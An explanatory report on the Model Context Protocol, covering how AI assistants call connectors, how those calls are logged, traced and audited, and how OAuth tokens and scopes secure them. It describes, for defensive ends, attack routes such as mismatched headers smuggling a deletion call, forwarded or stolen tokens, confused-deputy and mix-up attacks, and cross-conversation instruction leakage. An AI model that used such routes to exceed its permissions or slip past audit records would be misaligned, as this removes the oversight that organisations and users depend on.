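# Model Context Protocol connectors: how AI assistants use outside tools, and how that use is monitored and audited

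## Connectors, the protocol behind them, and what it means to observe them

A connector lets an AI assistant read data and take actions in another company's service, such as searching a mailbox, updating a sales record or opening a ticket in an issue tracker. Connectors usually work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published in November 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have since adopted it. One request to an assistant can pass through several companies' systems, and each company records its own part. Anyone who later wants to know what the assistant did, and on whose behalf, has to combine those records.

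### Why a language model needs tools

A language model takes in text and writes text, so by itself it cannot send an email, look up today's prices or query a company's database. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, lists the usual reasons for adding tools: actions with side effects, fresh or private data, output in a fixed format, and calls to existing systems. A model can summarise or translate a text without tools.

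An AI assistant uses outside tools through a loop between the model and the software around it. The application sends the model the user's message and a set of tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and input format. The model may reply with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The call has no effect on the outside world until software outside the model reads it and runs the operation. That software then adds the output to the conversation, and the application sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes either another tool call or an answer for the user.

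Anthropic explains that the model never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the tool's definition and the result. If an issue tracker returns "ticket created" although its database failed to save the ticket, the model can't detect the failure without making another call, and will most likely report success. Anyone reconstructing events therefore needs the other system's records to establish what that system did, because a transcript of the model's output shows only what the model asked for.

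Some tools run on the assistant provider's machines. Anthropic runs web search and code execution for Claude this way, so it holds the records of both Claude's requests and what the tools did in response. With a connector, the code that carries out the request usually belongs to someone else.

### Hosts, clients, servers and connectors

Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom integration, a problem Anthropic described in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Connecting ten assistants to a hundred services could take a thousand separate integrations, but if both sides use one shared protocol, it takes ten clients and a hundred servers.

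MCP connects a host to servers through clients. The host is the AI application the user works in, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent. A server is a program that offers tools and data and carries out calls to those tools. A client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with a single server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it then connects to a server for local files.

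A server can offer tools, resources (data for the host to read) and prompts (reusable templates). A connector is the same program from the user's side. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Anthropic's orientation page for developers, describes it as what people see once they have added an MCP server to Claude. They switch it on by name and don't need to know that a protocol is involved.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, the host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent and security policy. Servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The model can still carry data between servers, because it writes the arguments of each tool call and can copy into them anything it has read, including text from a different server.

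Where the server runs also affects who can monitor its use. A local server runs on the user's own device and typically serves a single client, for instance to let a desktop assistant read files. A remote server runs on the service's infrastructure and typically serves many clients at once. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, it offers an HTTP endpoint, which is an address that applications reach over the web. A local server's records, if it keeps any, are stored on an employee's laptop, where an employer may have trouble collecting them. A remote server's records are held by the connector maker, who can collect them easily but may have no reason to show them to the employer.

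### From one company's project to a shared standard

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it on 25 November 2024. At first, Anthropic supported only local servers, in its desktop application. It supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

MCP became a standard because Anthropic's competitors adopted it. In late March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support for MCP, starting with the company's toolkit for building agents. SiliconANGLE, in *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025), called the move notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. VentureBeat reported Microsoft's support at the same time. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025)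 that it was donating the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund together, and the protocol's existing maintainers kept their role.

The main change in the current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, was to make the protocol stateless. In earlier versions, the client and server opened a session with a handshake and, over the web, referred back to it with a session identifier. Now every request carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of client capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project made the change chiefly for reliability and scale, but it also affects monitoring. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, where a gateway (a service between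 clients and servers that checks, limits and records calls) can read it without opening the message. But anyone who used the session identifier to group related calls now needs another way to group them.

Every published figure for MCP's size shows growth, though the figures measure different things. The most common one counts downloads of software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic reported more than 97 million downloads a month in December 2025 for the Python and TypeScript kits alone. By 28 July 2026, the MCP project put the number at close to half a billion across four languages. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure above 700 million in November. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these numbers reflect development activity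 rather than the number of users.

Tool calls are a more relevant measure for monitoring. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a single month. Such a large multiple suggests that the January level was low, but doubling in a month still makes calls hard to review by hand.

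The size of Anthropic's connectors directory is harder to establish because the company's published counts may not cover the same entries. The company counted over 75 connectors in December 2025. On 8 June 2026, in *Observability for developers building connectors* (2026), it counted over 300 "third-party connectors", which excludes any that Anthropic built itself. Seven weeks later, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), it counted over 950 MCP servers in the directory, which appears to include every entry, whoever built it. According to Anthropic's *Connectors directory*, the catalogue also mixes "verified" connectors, which the company has reviewed, with "community" connectors, which have only passed automated checks. Anthropic did not state in June whether its 300 included both.

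So the two numbers are not directly comparable, though some of the growth is probably real. Since the June announcement, developers can also submit connectors from inside Claude, and Anthropic now lists new submissions as community connectors by default. DirJournal's *The Claude Connectors List, Organized by People Who Build Directories (2026)* (2026) counted 369 entries on 19 June, but its figure for the start of the year is lower than Anthropic's own for December, so it deserves little weight. Anthropic's undated catalogue page, *Connectors and plugins*, gives a total of 1,227.

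None of these counts covers everything an employee might connect. Anthropic also lets users add an unlisted server by its web address, as a "custom" connector that Anthropic has not reviewed, so an organisation cannot inventory its connectors from the directory alone. Custom connectors may also explain why Faisal reported more than 10,000 connectors available for Claude in November.

### A complaint and a ticket

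A small invented example shows who is involved. A support worker at an online furniture shop uses an AI assistant that the shop pays for. She has switched on two connectors, one for the shop's email service and one for its issue tracker, each made by a different company. She types, "Find this morning's complaint about a double charge and open a ticket for the billing team." This is an ordinary task. Claude's directory includes connectors for Gmail and the issue tracker Linear, and Anthropic's help pages use creating a Linear ticket as an example.

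In the simplest case, the model takes three turns. In the first, it writes a call to the email connector's search tool, and the email server returns the text of the complaint. In the second, it writes a call to the tracker's tool for creating tickets, with a title and description based on the complaint, and the tracker's server returns a ticket number. In the third, it writes a reply to the support worker saying that the ticket is open.

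| Party | What it handles | What it wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| User (the support worker) | The request and the final answer | Whether the right ticket exists and what it contains |
| Customer organisation (the shop) | The staff accounts, the mailbox and the tracker's contents | Which staff use which connectors, what data went where, and who authorised it |
| Assistant provider | The conversation, the tool definitions, both calls and both results | Whether the model chose the right tools, and whether anyone is misusing the service |
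| Maker of the email connector | One search and the messages it returned | Whether the search worked, how long it took, and whether the caller had permission |
| Maker of the tracker connector | One new ticket and its text | The same, for the ticket |

The tracker company receives a paragraph about a double charge and cannot tell from the call that the words came from an email. The email company sees a search and learns nothing about the ticket. The assistant provider sees both calls, but its only evidence of what happened inside the two services is the servers' replies. Anthropic says that it does not run third-party connectors' servers or control how they handle data, and that their developers can change the tools at any time. The shop has the most at stake, because the mailbox and the tracker are its own, but it runs none of the software in the chain and so depends on the records that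 the other companies choose to keep and share.

The shopper who wrote the complaint also has an interest here. She never used the assistant, but her message, perhaps with her address and order history, has passed through it into a second company's database.

### Metrics, logs, traces and audit logs

Observability is how well someone can work out from a system's records what it did and why. Engineers borrowed the word from control theory, and they usually approach it through three kinds of records.

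A metric is a number measured over time, such as tool calls per hour or the share of calls that fail. Metrics take up little storage and are good at showing that something has gone wrong. If ticket creation normally fails once in a hundred calls and today fails once in five, a metric will show the increase, but not whether the support worker's ticket was among the failures. She needs a log to find that out. A log is a series of timestamped entries for individual events. An entry might record that the ticket tool ran at 10:42, succeeded and took 0.8 seconds.

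A trace links the events that belong to one request, and each timed step within it is called a span. A full trace of the furniture shop's request would have one span for the whole wait, from the support worker's message to the assistant's answer. That span would contain spans for the model's three turns and the two tool calls, and the tool calls would in turn contain spans for the work each server did in its own database. The July 2026 specification fixes the names of the fields that carry the information linking these spans. In its post on the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project described a trace that starts in the host, follows a call through the client and the server to whatever the server calls next, and appears as a single tree. Any monitoring product compatible with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, could display it. The protocol makes such a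 trace possible, but three companies would still have to record their spans and agree to put them in the same place.

An audit log is a record kept to establish afterwards who did what, when and with whose authority. It may look like an ordinary log, but it has to meet a stricter standard. The 10:42 entry would be enough for a programmer, but an auditor would also want to know whose account made the call, whether that person asked for the ticket or the model decided on it unprompted, and whether anyone could have edited the entry since.

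The "why" in the definition of observability is harder to answer for a language model than for conventional software. When an ordinary program opens a ticket, a programmer can point to the line of code responsible. The model chose its call after reading a request, a set of tool definitions and an email, so a record must include those texts to explain the choice. That means keeping the shopper's complaint, along with any personal data in it. Whatever the log format, retaining less personal data makes the model's choice harder to explain.

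MCP standardises the exchange between client and server but leaves the design of the application around it to developers (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026). Their paper, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers. It found that 90.8% logged at least part of the life of a tool call, while only 37.2% made a person approve a call before it ran. An application could count towards the first figure by logging a single line noting that a call took place. The study also covers only public code, so it gives little indication of what the large commercial assistants record. The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated the protocol's own logging feature, through which a server could send log messages to the client. The feature will keep working for at least a year, but new software should not adopt it.

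How good a set of records is depends on what it is used for. Debugging means finding out why something failed to fix it. The tracker company's engineers can do that with a sample of recent calls and their error messages, and can delete those records after a few weeks without losing much. They rarely need to know who the user was.

Security monitoring looks for signs of misuse while there is still time to act. If the support worker's account suddenly searched four thousand emails at night, the shop would want an alert within minutes. The shop needs to monitor every call, because a sample could miss the one that mattered. It also needs to know what is normal for that account so it can notice unusual activity.

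Accountability concerns disputes that may arise much later. The shopper might learn after eight months that outside contractors could read a ticket containing her home address. The shop would have to establish whether its employee asked to include the address or the model added it, and whose permission the call ran under. By then the debugging records would be gone, and the security team would have had no reason to look because one new ticket on a weekday morning is normal.

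## What happens when an assistant calls a tool

The furniture shop's request produces only a few messages between the assistant and its two connectors. Each message is a short piece of structured text in JSON-RPC, a general-purpose format in which one program asks another to run a named operation and gets back a reply marked with the request's number. The shop can later establish how the ticket came about only if someone has kept these messages or a summary of them. This walkthrough follows the specification dated 28 July 2026 and assumes that both connectors are remote servers.

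### Finding out which tools exist

A client can start by sending a server a `server/discover` request, which returns the protocol versions the server supports, its capabilities and usually its name. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to support this request but makes sending it optional for clients. A client can instead make its call directly, and if the server doesn't support the client's protocol version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support. The discovery reply may also include plain-language guidance for the model on how to use the server, so a connector's maker can give the model text to read before any tool runs.

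The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out what each definition contains. The tool's input format is given as a schema, a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts and the type of each one. The tracker's definition might have the name `create_ticket`, a sentence explaining that the tool opens a new ticket, and a schema with fields for a title, a description and a team. A definition can also include annotations about the tool's behaviour, such as a label marking it as read-only. The server's maker writes those labels, and a tool labelled read-only could still delete something, so clients must not trust annotations unless they trust the server.

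The list can differ between users, because a server may leave out tools the caller has no permission to use. It can also change over time. An investigator who wants to know which tools the model could choose from at a given time therefore needs a stored copy of the list the client received, because the connector's current documentation may not match it.

The host then puts the definitions and the support worker's message into the model's context (the text the model reads before it writes). If the email and tracker servers both offer a tool named `search`, the host has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix to each name. The assistant provider's log may then show `email_search` where the email company's log shows `search`.

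The model then writes a call to search the email. After reading the complaint, it writes a second call to create a ticket. Neither request has a standard field for recording why the model made it.

### The request itself

The tracker's client sends something like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Mcp-Name: create_ticket
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
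MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_ticket",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Customer charged twice for one order",
      "description": "Complaint received by email this morning.",
      "team": "billing"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
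      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ShopAssistant", "version": "3.1"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool's name and the `arguments`, and the host's software added everything else. A real request would usually also carry an access token in another header, and the tracker uses that token to identify the account making the call.

The lines above the gap are headers, and the JSON below is the body. `Mcp-Method` gives the operation and `Mcp-Name` the tool, both copied from the body for gateways to read. If a gateway checked only the headers and the server acted only on the body, a request could name a harmless search tool in its header and a deletion tool in its body, and the deletion would run. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes the body to reject requests whose headers and body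 disagree, with the error code -32020. Servers on older versions don't make this check, so a gateway that enforces rules by reading headers should refuse any request that doesn't declare a version requiring it.

Headers normally leave out the arguments, so a gateway that reads only headers can count new tickets but can't read their contents. A server can request that clients copy particular arguments, such as the region where a database query should run, into extra headers. The specification advises against copying passwords or personal data this way, because intermediaries on the network can read the headers.

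The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. It only has to differ from the `id`s of the client's other unanswered requests, so it can be reused later. An audit log therefore needs another way to identify the call.

The `_meta` field holds information about the request. It must include the protocol version and a list of the optional features that the client can handle. Here the list contains only elicitation, the ability to put a server's question to the user. A server must reject a request that lacks either entry. The sample request in the Model Context Protocol project's release announcement lacks both, so a server that follows the final text would reject it.

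The Model Context Protocol proposal that removed the handshake required the client to send its name and version under `clientInfo`, but the final text, in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), only recommends this. The *Overview* also warns that the protocol does not verify these details and that they should not be used for security decisions. Any program can call itself ShopAssistant, so the field is weak evidence in a dispute, though a connector maker can use it for rough statistics on which assistants call its tools. `_meta` can also carry the identifiers that link one company's trace to another's.

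None of the required fields identifies the conversation, quotes the support worker's words or gives the source of the text in `description`.

### What can come back

A reply can take five forms:

| Reply | How the client recognises it | Example from the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal result | `resultType` is `complete` | The new ticket's number |
| Tool error | `resultType` is `complete`, but `isError` is true | No team has the name "billing" |
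| Protocol error | An `error` with a numeric code replaces the result | The server has no tool called `create_ticket` |
| Request for more input | `resultType` is `input_required` | Which of two billing teams should get the ticket? |
| Task handle | `resultType` is `task` | An identifier for a long export that is still running |

A normal result contains text for the model to read, and sometimes the same data in structured fields for software to process.

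Tool errors are easy to miss in monitoring. If the tracker has no team called "billing", its server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation such as "unknown team". The exchange still counts as successful under the protocol, and the web response would normally carry the usual success code. A dashboard that counts failed web requests would show nothing wrong even if every attempt to open a ticket failed this way. Tool errors are returned as results because the model can often use the explanation to fix its own mistake, so the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass them on to the model. Passing on protocol errors is optional, since the model is less likely to be able to fix a malformed request. A host may handle protocol errors itself, and the model's transcript then won't contain them.

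A server that needs more information to complete a call returns `input_required`. Suppose the shop has separate billing teams for Britain and Germany. The tracker's reply contains a question about which team to use, the client shows it to the support worker, and the client then sends the original call again with her answer attached. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires the repeated call to have a new `id`, because each request must be independent. The server can also include a `requestState`, a string that the client returns without reading or changing it, so that a different copy of the server can continue the work. Because the string passes through software that the server's maker does not control, the server must treat it as something that may have been tampered with. If the string affects permissions or the outcome of the call, the server must protect it cryptographically.

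A log shows this one ticket as two calls to `create_ticket` with different numbers, and only the second call created the ticket. If the support worker closes her laptop instead of answering, the log contains only the first call. Servers must not assume that a client will send the second.

The project's description of the May 2026 release candidate, a near-final version, spelled this value `inputRequired`. A client must treat any unrecognised `resultType` as invalid, so a server built from the May example would fail with clients that follow the final text. The project also made it a rule that a server may question the user only while it is handling a request from the client, so every such question can be traced to something that the user or the assistant started.

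Long jobs use Tasks, an official extension to the protocol. If the support worker asks for an export of last year's tickets, the tracker can reply at once with a task identifier, and the client checks on progress with `tasks/get` requests until the job ends. The server alone decides whether to handle a call this way, but it can do so only if the client has declared support for tasks in that request. Several of the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* could mislead someone reading the records:

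- The status `completed` includes jobs whose tool reported an error. `failed` is only for protocol errors.
- Cancellation is a request. The server has to acknowledge it but does not have to stop working, and the client may forget the task as soon as it has asked. A user who presses "stop" may hear nothing more about an export that runs to the end.
- In `tasks/get` requests, the `Mcp-Name` header contains the task's identifier instead of a tool name. A gateway that wants to know which tool is running has to remember the call that created the task.

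Another official extension, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form for editing the new ticket. The host displays the page in a sandboxed frame, which isolates it from the rest of the application. Tools declare their page templates in advance, so a host can review them before showing anything. When the support worker clicks a button in the form, the page sends a request through the host in the same message format as the rest of the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol project, this request goes through the same consent and audit path as a direct tool call. A tool call may therefore come from a person's click, with no decision by the model, and a useful audit log would have to record which it was.

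### Why the protocol dropped sessions

Under the previous version of the specification, dated 25 November 2025, the tracker's client had to complete the handshake, which began with an `initialize` request, before sending any request about the ticket. It then had to attach any session identifier it received to every later request.

This arrangement made large services awkward to run. A busy connector runs as many identical copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. But a session usually existed only in the memory of the copy that had opened it, and was lost if that copy crashed. Operators had to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store. The Model Context Protocol proposal rejected making the handshake optional, because developers would then have had to implement and test two ways of working in every client and server.

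The other problem was that clients defined a session differently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reported that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call and that Claude's web app had done the same until recently. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, while web clients typically opened one for each page load. Almost no clients could resume a session after losing the connection.

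So a server that stored a shopping basket under the session identifier would lose the basket between two calls from ChatGPT. With a desktop application, the same server would put items from separate conversations into one basket. The Agentic AI Foundation described a worse case, in which instructions from one conversation influenced another because both shared state on the server.

Alexander reports an automated survey of how much software depended on sessions, in which a language model sorted 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers into categories. In 90% of them, the application code never referred to the session identifier, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. Gateways that used it to route requests made up 0.7%, and Alexander expected these to be the hardest to change because they needed a redesign, not just an edit. The survey supports the claim that most servers could change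 with little work. It is weaker evidence about the big commercial connectors, which are often closed-source and carry far more traffic than a typical open-source server.

Some of the remaining users wanted sessions for monitoring. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions. The server worked well, but the team could not tell which clients were making which calls, so it adopted session identifiers for analytics. Alexander responds that grouping calls by session was never reliable. For example, ChatGPT opened a session for each call, which would have put each call in its own group. He suggests grouping calls by the signed-in user or by an identifier attached to each request.

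He seems right that monitoring lost less than it might appear. But a user's account doesn't show which conversation a call came from. If the support worker has three chats open, the tracker receives calls from all three under one account and can't reliably separate them unless the assistant provider adds its own identifier.

### Handles that the model carries

Some tools still need to keep information between calls. In the new design, the server gives the model an identifier, called a handle, and the model includes it in later calls. In the specification's example, a tool called `create_basket` returns the identifier of a new shopping basket, and the model passes that identifier to `add_item`. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text.

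This is usually nothing new. If the support worker now types "add the order number to that ticket", the model copies the ticket number from the earlier result into a new call. Alexander points out that Linear, Notion, GitHub and Stripe already worked this way. Handles are also more flexible than sessions. An assistant that uses several subagents (helper models, each working on part of a job) can give them all the same basket but separate browsers, whereas with a shared session they would have to share both. Because handles are kept in the conversation, they are still available when the user closes the application and comes back the next day.

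Handles also help anyone reconstructing events. The Agentic AI Foundation welcomed the change because it moves state out of hidden transport data to where auditors can inspect it. In the shop's case, the ticket number appears in the result that created the ticket and in the arguments of every later call that changes it, so an auditor can trace the ticket from start to finish in the tracker's own logs. But handles only connect calls that share one. The email search and the creation of the ticket share no identifier, and the shop would need to link those two calls if the shopper complained about her address.

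The model can miscopy the handle, or lose it when the host shortens a long conversation by summarising it. Alexander says that current models carry such identifiers reliably, but gives no figures. Handles also appear in places where session identifiers did not, such as chat logs and text that people paste elsewhere, so a server should check the caller's permission on every call and never treat knowing the handle as proof of a right to use it. If a server has no sign-in, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it needs to be impossible to guess and should expire.

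Session identifiers had a similar but less visible weakness. In the official Python development kit, the session manager did not check whether the person presenting an identifier had opened that session.

### Reusing tool lists

With sessions gone, a client can reuse a tool list. Previously, the protocol allowed a server to offer different tools in each session, so a client had to fetch the list every time to be sure its list was correct. An assistant that sent out 20 subagents, each with access to five connectors, would make 100 list requests. Now it can make five and share the results among the subagents.

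The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes two fields that control how a list of tools is cached. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` controls who may share it. A `private` list may be reused only for requests made with the same authorisation. A gateway may store a `public` list and give it to any user, even if the server required a sign-in to produce it. A connector maker who marks a personalised list as public could therefore show one employee's tools to another. The server still has to check permissions when someone calls a tool.

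The freshness period is only a hint. A server can change its tools before the period ends, and it can notify only clients that have subscribed. If a client fails to fetch a new list, it may keep using the expired one. The model may therefore choose a tool based on a description that the connector maker has already replaced. To explain that choice, an investigator would need the client's copy of the list at the time, because the server's current list could be different.

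The Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that servers built with the official Python kit mark every list as private and immediately out of date by default. Clients therefore have little reason to cache a list until the developer changes the setting. Clients are also free to ignore these hints.

### Old and new versions side by side

The protocol dropped sessions without a transition period. Servers that relied on sessions could stay on an older version until their makers rewrote them, and a client that supports both versions can talk to either kind of server. The official Model Context Protocol kit for TypeScript, a common web programming language, can serve both versions from one address. A connector's logs may therefore mix the two styles for some time, and monitoring software built for only one will misread part of the traffic.

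The same release introduced a policy meant to make later removals less disruptive. Each feature is now Active, Deprecated or Removed, and must stay Deprecated for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it so. A serious security flaw can shorten the wait to ninety days. After that, the maintainers can remove the feature without a new proposal or leave it in place indefinitely. Under the twelve-month rule, the protocol's own logging feature can be removed in late July 2027 at the earliest.

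Developers may have less time than many expect to move off HTTP+SSE, an older method of sending messages over the web. The Model Context Protocol release announcement promised them a year, but the formal policy allows the method's removal three months after the policy's adoption, because the method has been officially deprecated since March 2025.

### What the protocol leaves open

The Model Context Protocol specification separates what software "must" do from what it "should" do. A "should" is a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and most of the rules that protect the user are of this kind. For example, there should always be a person able to refuse a tool call, and applications should show when a tool is running and ask for confirmation. The specification doesn't prescribe any particular way of involving the user, so an assistant that opens tickets without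 asking can still comply. This helps explain why Majeed and colleagues found so few applications that required approval.

Clients should also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent accidental data leaks. This might be the most useful safeguard for the shop. If the model had put the shopper's home address into the ticket's description, the support worker could have noticed it before the text reached the tracker company. The safeguard only works if she reads the text, and someone who opens forty tickets a day may stop reading it.

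Servers face firmer rules, which require them to check the inputs they receive, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools, and clean up their output. But the protocol gives a client no way to confirm that a server does any of this. A careless server can still send well-formed replies, so the shop has to judge the connector maker by other means, such as a contract, a security review or the maker's reputation.

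The specification has one line on record-keeping, which recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes. It does not cover which details to record, how long to keep them or who may read them, and the matching list of requirements for servers does not include logging. A tracker company could therefore meet every requirement on that list without recording who created a ticket.

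## Sign-in, tokens and whose permission a tool call uses

When the support worker switched on the connector and approved access in her browser, the assistant obtained an access token that identifies her to the tracker. MCP handles this with OAuth, a common web standard that lets someone give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password.

Sign-in is optional in MCP. Remote servers that support it should follow the protocol's OAuth rules, while local servers should take their credentials from the machine they run on.

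### Connecting a service step by step

The tracker's MCP server holds the tickets and checks tokens but, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, does not issue them. An authorisation server does that, after signing the user in. The tracker company may run its own authorisation server or use another company's. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out this sequence:

1. The client sends the tracker's server a request without a token. The server refuses it with the web status code 401, and its reply points to a metadata document and should list the permissions needed.
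2. The client fetches the document, which names one or more authorisation servers. It picks one and fetches a second document with the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
3. The client gets a client ID, which tells the authorisation server which application is asking, unless it already has one.
4. The client opens the support worker's browser at the authorisation server. She signs in, sees a consent screen with the application's name and the access it wants, and approves.
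5. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the assistant with a single-use code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and often for a refresh token too.
7. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the tracker.

The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. Before opening the browser, the client creates a random secret and sends the authorisation server only a value computed from it. The client sends the secret itself in step 6, so someone who intercepts only the code can't redeem it. This safeguard is called PKCE, and clients must refuse to continue if an authorisation server doesn't advertise support for it. It matters more for assistants than for ordinary websites, because a program on an employee's laptop can't reliably keep its own permanent password secret.

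The address the browser returns to in step 5 also needs protection, because whoever controls it receives the code. The client must register this address in advance, and the authorisation server must check that the address in the request exactly matches the registered one.

The support worker's approval covers later calls as well as the first. If she connects the tracker in March, a ticket the model opens in June still relies on that approval, unless the assistant also asks her to approve individual actions. An auditor who wants to know who authorised the June ticket needs the authorisation server's record from March.

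### Scopes and refresh

Each access token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading tickets or creating them. The client should request the scopes listed in the server's 401 reply. If the reply listed none, the client requests every scope the server has published. That fallback is safe only if the published list is short, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does this, an assistant that only needs to read tickets could get permission to delete them, and so could anyone who stole its token. A single catch-all scope also makes audit records less useful, because the scope doesn't show what the user meant to allow.

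A connector can start with few permissions and request more as it needs them. Suppose the support worker's token covers only reading, and she asks the assistant to create a ticket. The server should refuse the call with the status code 403 and name the missing scope. The client then sends her through the consent screen again, requesting the old scopes and the new one together, and retries the call. The guidance advises servers to log each of these increases with an identifier, so an investigator could see exactly when the assistant gained permission to create tickets. But because the client requests the combined set each time, permissions tend to accumulate over the life of a connection.

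Scopes only limit what the token can be used for. The tracker still has to check whether the support worker herself may write to the billing team's queue.

Access tokens should be short-lived, so that a leaked one soon stops working. A refresh token lets the client get a new access token without involving the user. The authorisation server decides whether to issue a refresh token, and must replace it regularly for clients that can't keep a secret. Because the client can refresh without the user, a new access token in the records is not evidence that the support worker was at her desk.

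### Why a token must work at one server only

The support worker's assistant holds one token for the email service and another for the tracker. If the email server accepted tokens meant for other services, a dishonest connector she had switched on could use the token it had received to read her mail. MCP therefore ties each token to one server, known as its audience. The client names the server when it sends her to sign in and again when it exchanges the resulting code for a token. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that naming the server helps only when the authorisation server supports it, but clients must do so either way.

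A connector that gives access to another company's service needs a second token. If an independent developer had built the email connector, for example, its server would need access to the email company's systems. The specification requires the connector to obtain a separate token from the email company's authorisation server, and forbids it from forwarding the token that the assistant sent, even though that would be easier.

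Forwarding tokens would weaken security and make the records less reliable. A connector that passes on tokens unchecked gives anyone holding a stolen one an easy way to use it, and can bypass rate limits and monitoring that depend on knowing a token's intended audience. If the connector can't read the token, it also can't tell which client is calling. The email company's log may show the request as coming from a source and identity other than the connector that sent it, so after a leak the shop could spend days questioning the wrong company.

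Using separate tokens creates a different risk, called the confused deputy problem. The connector typically has one fixed client ID at the email company, whichever assistant is calling. Once the support worker has approved that ID, the email company's sign-in page may save her choice and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker who registers a client with the connector can try to exploit that saved approval. To prevent this, the connector must show its own consent page for each new client before sending her to the email company's sign-in page.

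### How the rules changed

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 5 November 2024, did not cover sign-in in its core specification, though clients and servers could agree on their own methods. This was tolerable for programs running on the user's own machine, but remote services would have needed custom sign-in code for each connector, which was the problem MCP was supposed to solve.

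On 26 March 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted OAuth and required clients to use PKCE. The MCP server also issued the tokens in its worked example, although the text allowed for a separate authorisation server. Eight days later Aaron Parecki (2025) argued in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that the diagrams had confused people and that MCP servers didn't need to handle authorisation themselves. Parecki is now director of identity standards at Okta, which sells sign-in systems to companies.

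The revision of 18 June 2025 incorporated his changes. It narrowed MCP servers' role to checking tokens and gave clients a standard way to find the authorisation server. It also introduced a requirement that clients name the intended server when requesting a token. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) describes this requirement as a defence against malicious servers obtaining access tokens.

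The next weakness was in client registration. An assistant's maker can't register it by hand with every service its users might want, so the March 2025 rules had recommended dynamic registration, in which a program sends the authorisation server a name and a return address and gets a client ID back. Unless the server adds further checks, anyone can register under any name. On 25 November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) made client ID metadata documents the preferred method when the client and server have no existing relationship. With this method, the client ID is a web address where the assistant's maker publishes the assistant's name and permitted return addresses. The authorisation server fetches the document and checks that the return address in the request is on the list. An impostor can still publish a document, but only at a web address it controls.

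A metadata document should also help with records, because it can give every copy of an assistant the same ID, at a domain that an investigator can look up. With dynamic registration, each installation can have a different ID.

Metadata documents don't fully protect desktop assistants from impersonation. Desktop assistants usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address that means "this computer", and the document can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program on the support worker's laptop could present a well-known assistant's ID, and the consent screen would show that assistant's real name. Authorisation servers must display the host name of the return address and should add a warning when it is `localhost`. Displaying the host name helps little when the real assistant also runs on the laptop, because genuine and fake requests would both show `localhost`.

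The November revision also introduced the stepwise requests for extra scopes, so that connectors had less reason to ask for everything at the start.

The main security change of 28 July 2026 addresses mix-up attacks. An assistant deals with many authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to make the client send them a code issued by an honest server. PKCE doesn't stop this, because the client sends its secret along with the code. Under the new rule, the client records which authorisation server it chose before opening the browser. The response should identify its sender in the `iss` (issuer) field, and the client must check that against its record before redeeming the code. The Model Context Protocol project says these attacks are more prevalent where one client talks to many servers, as in MCP.

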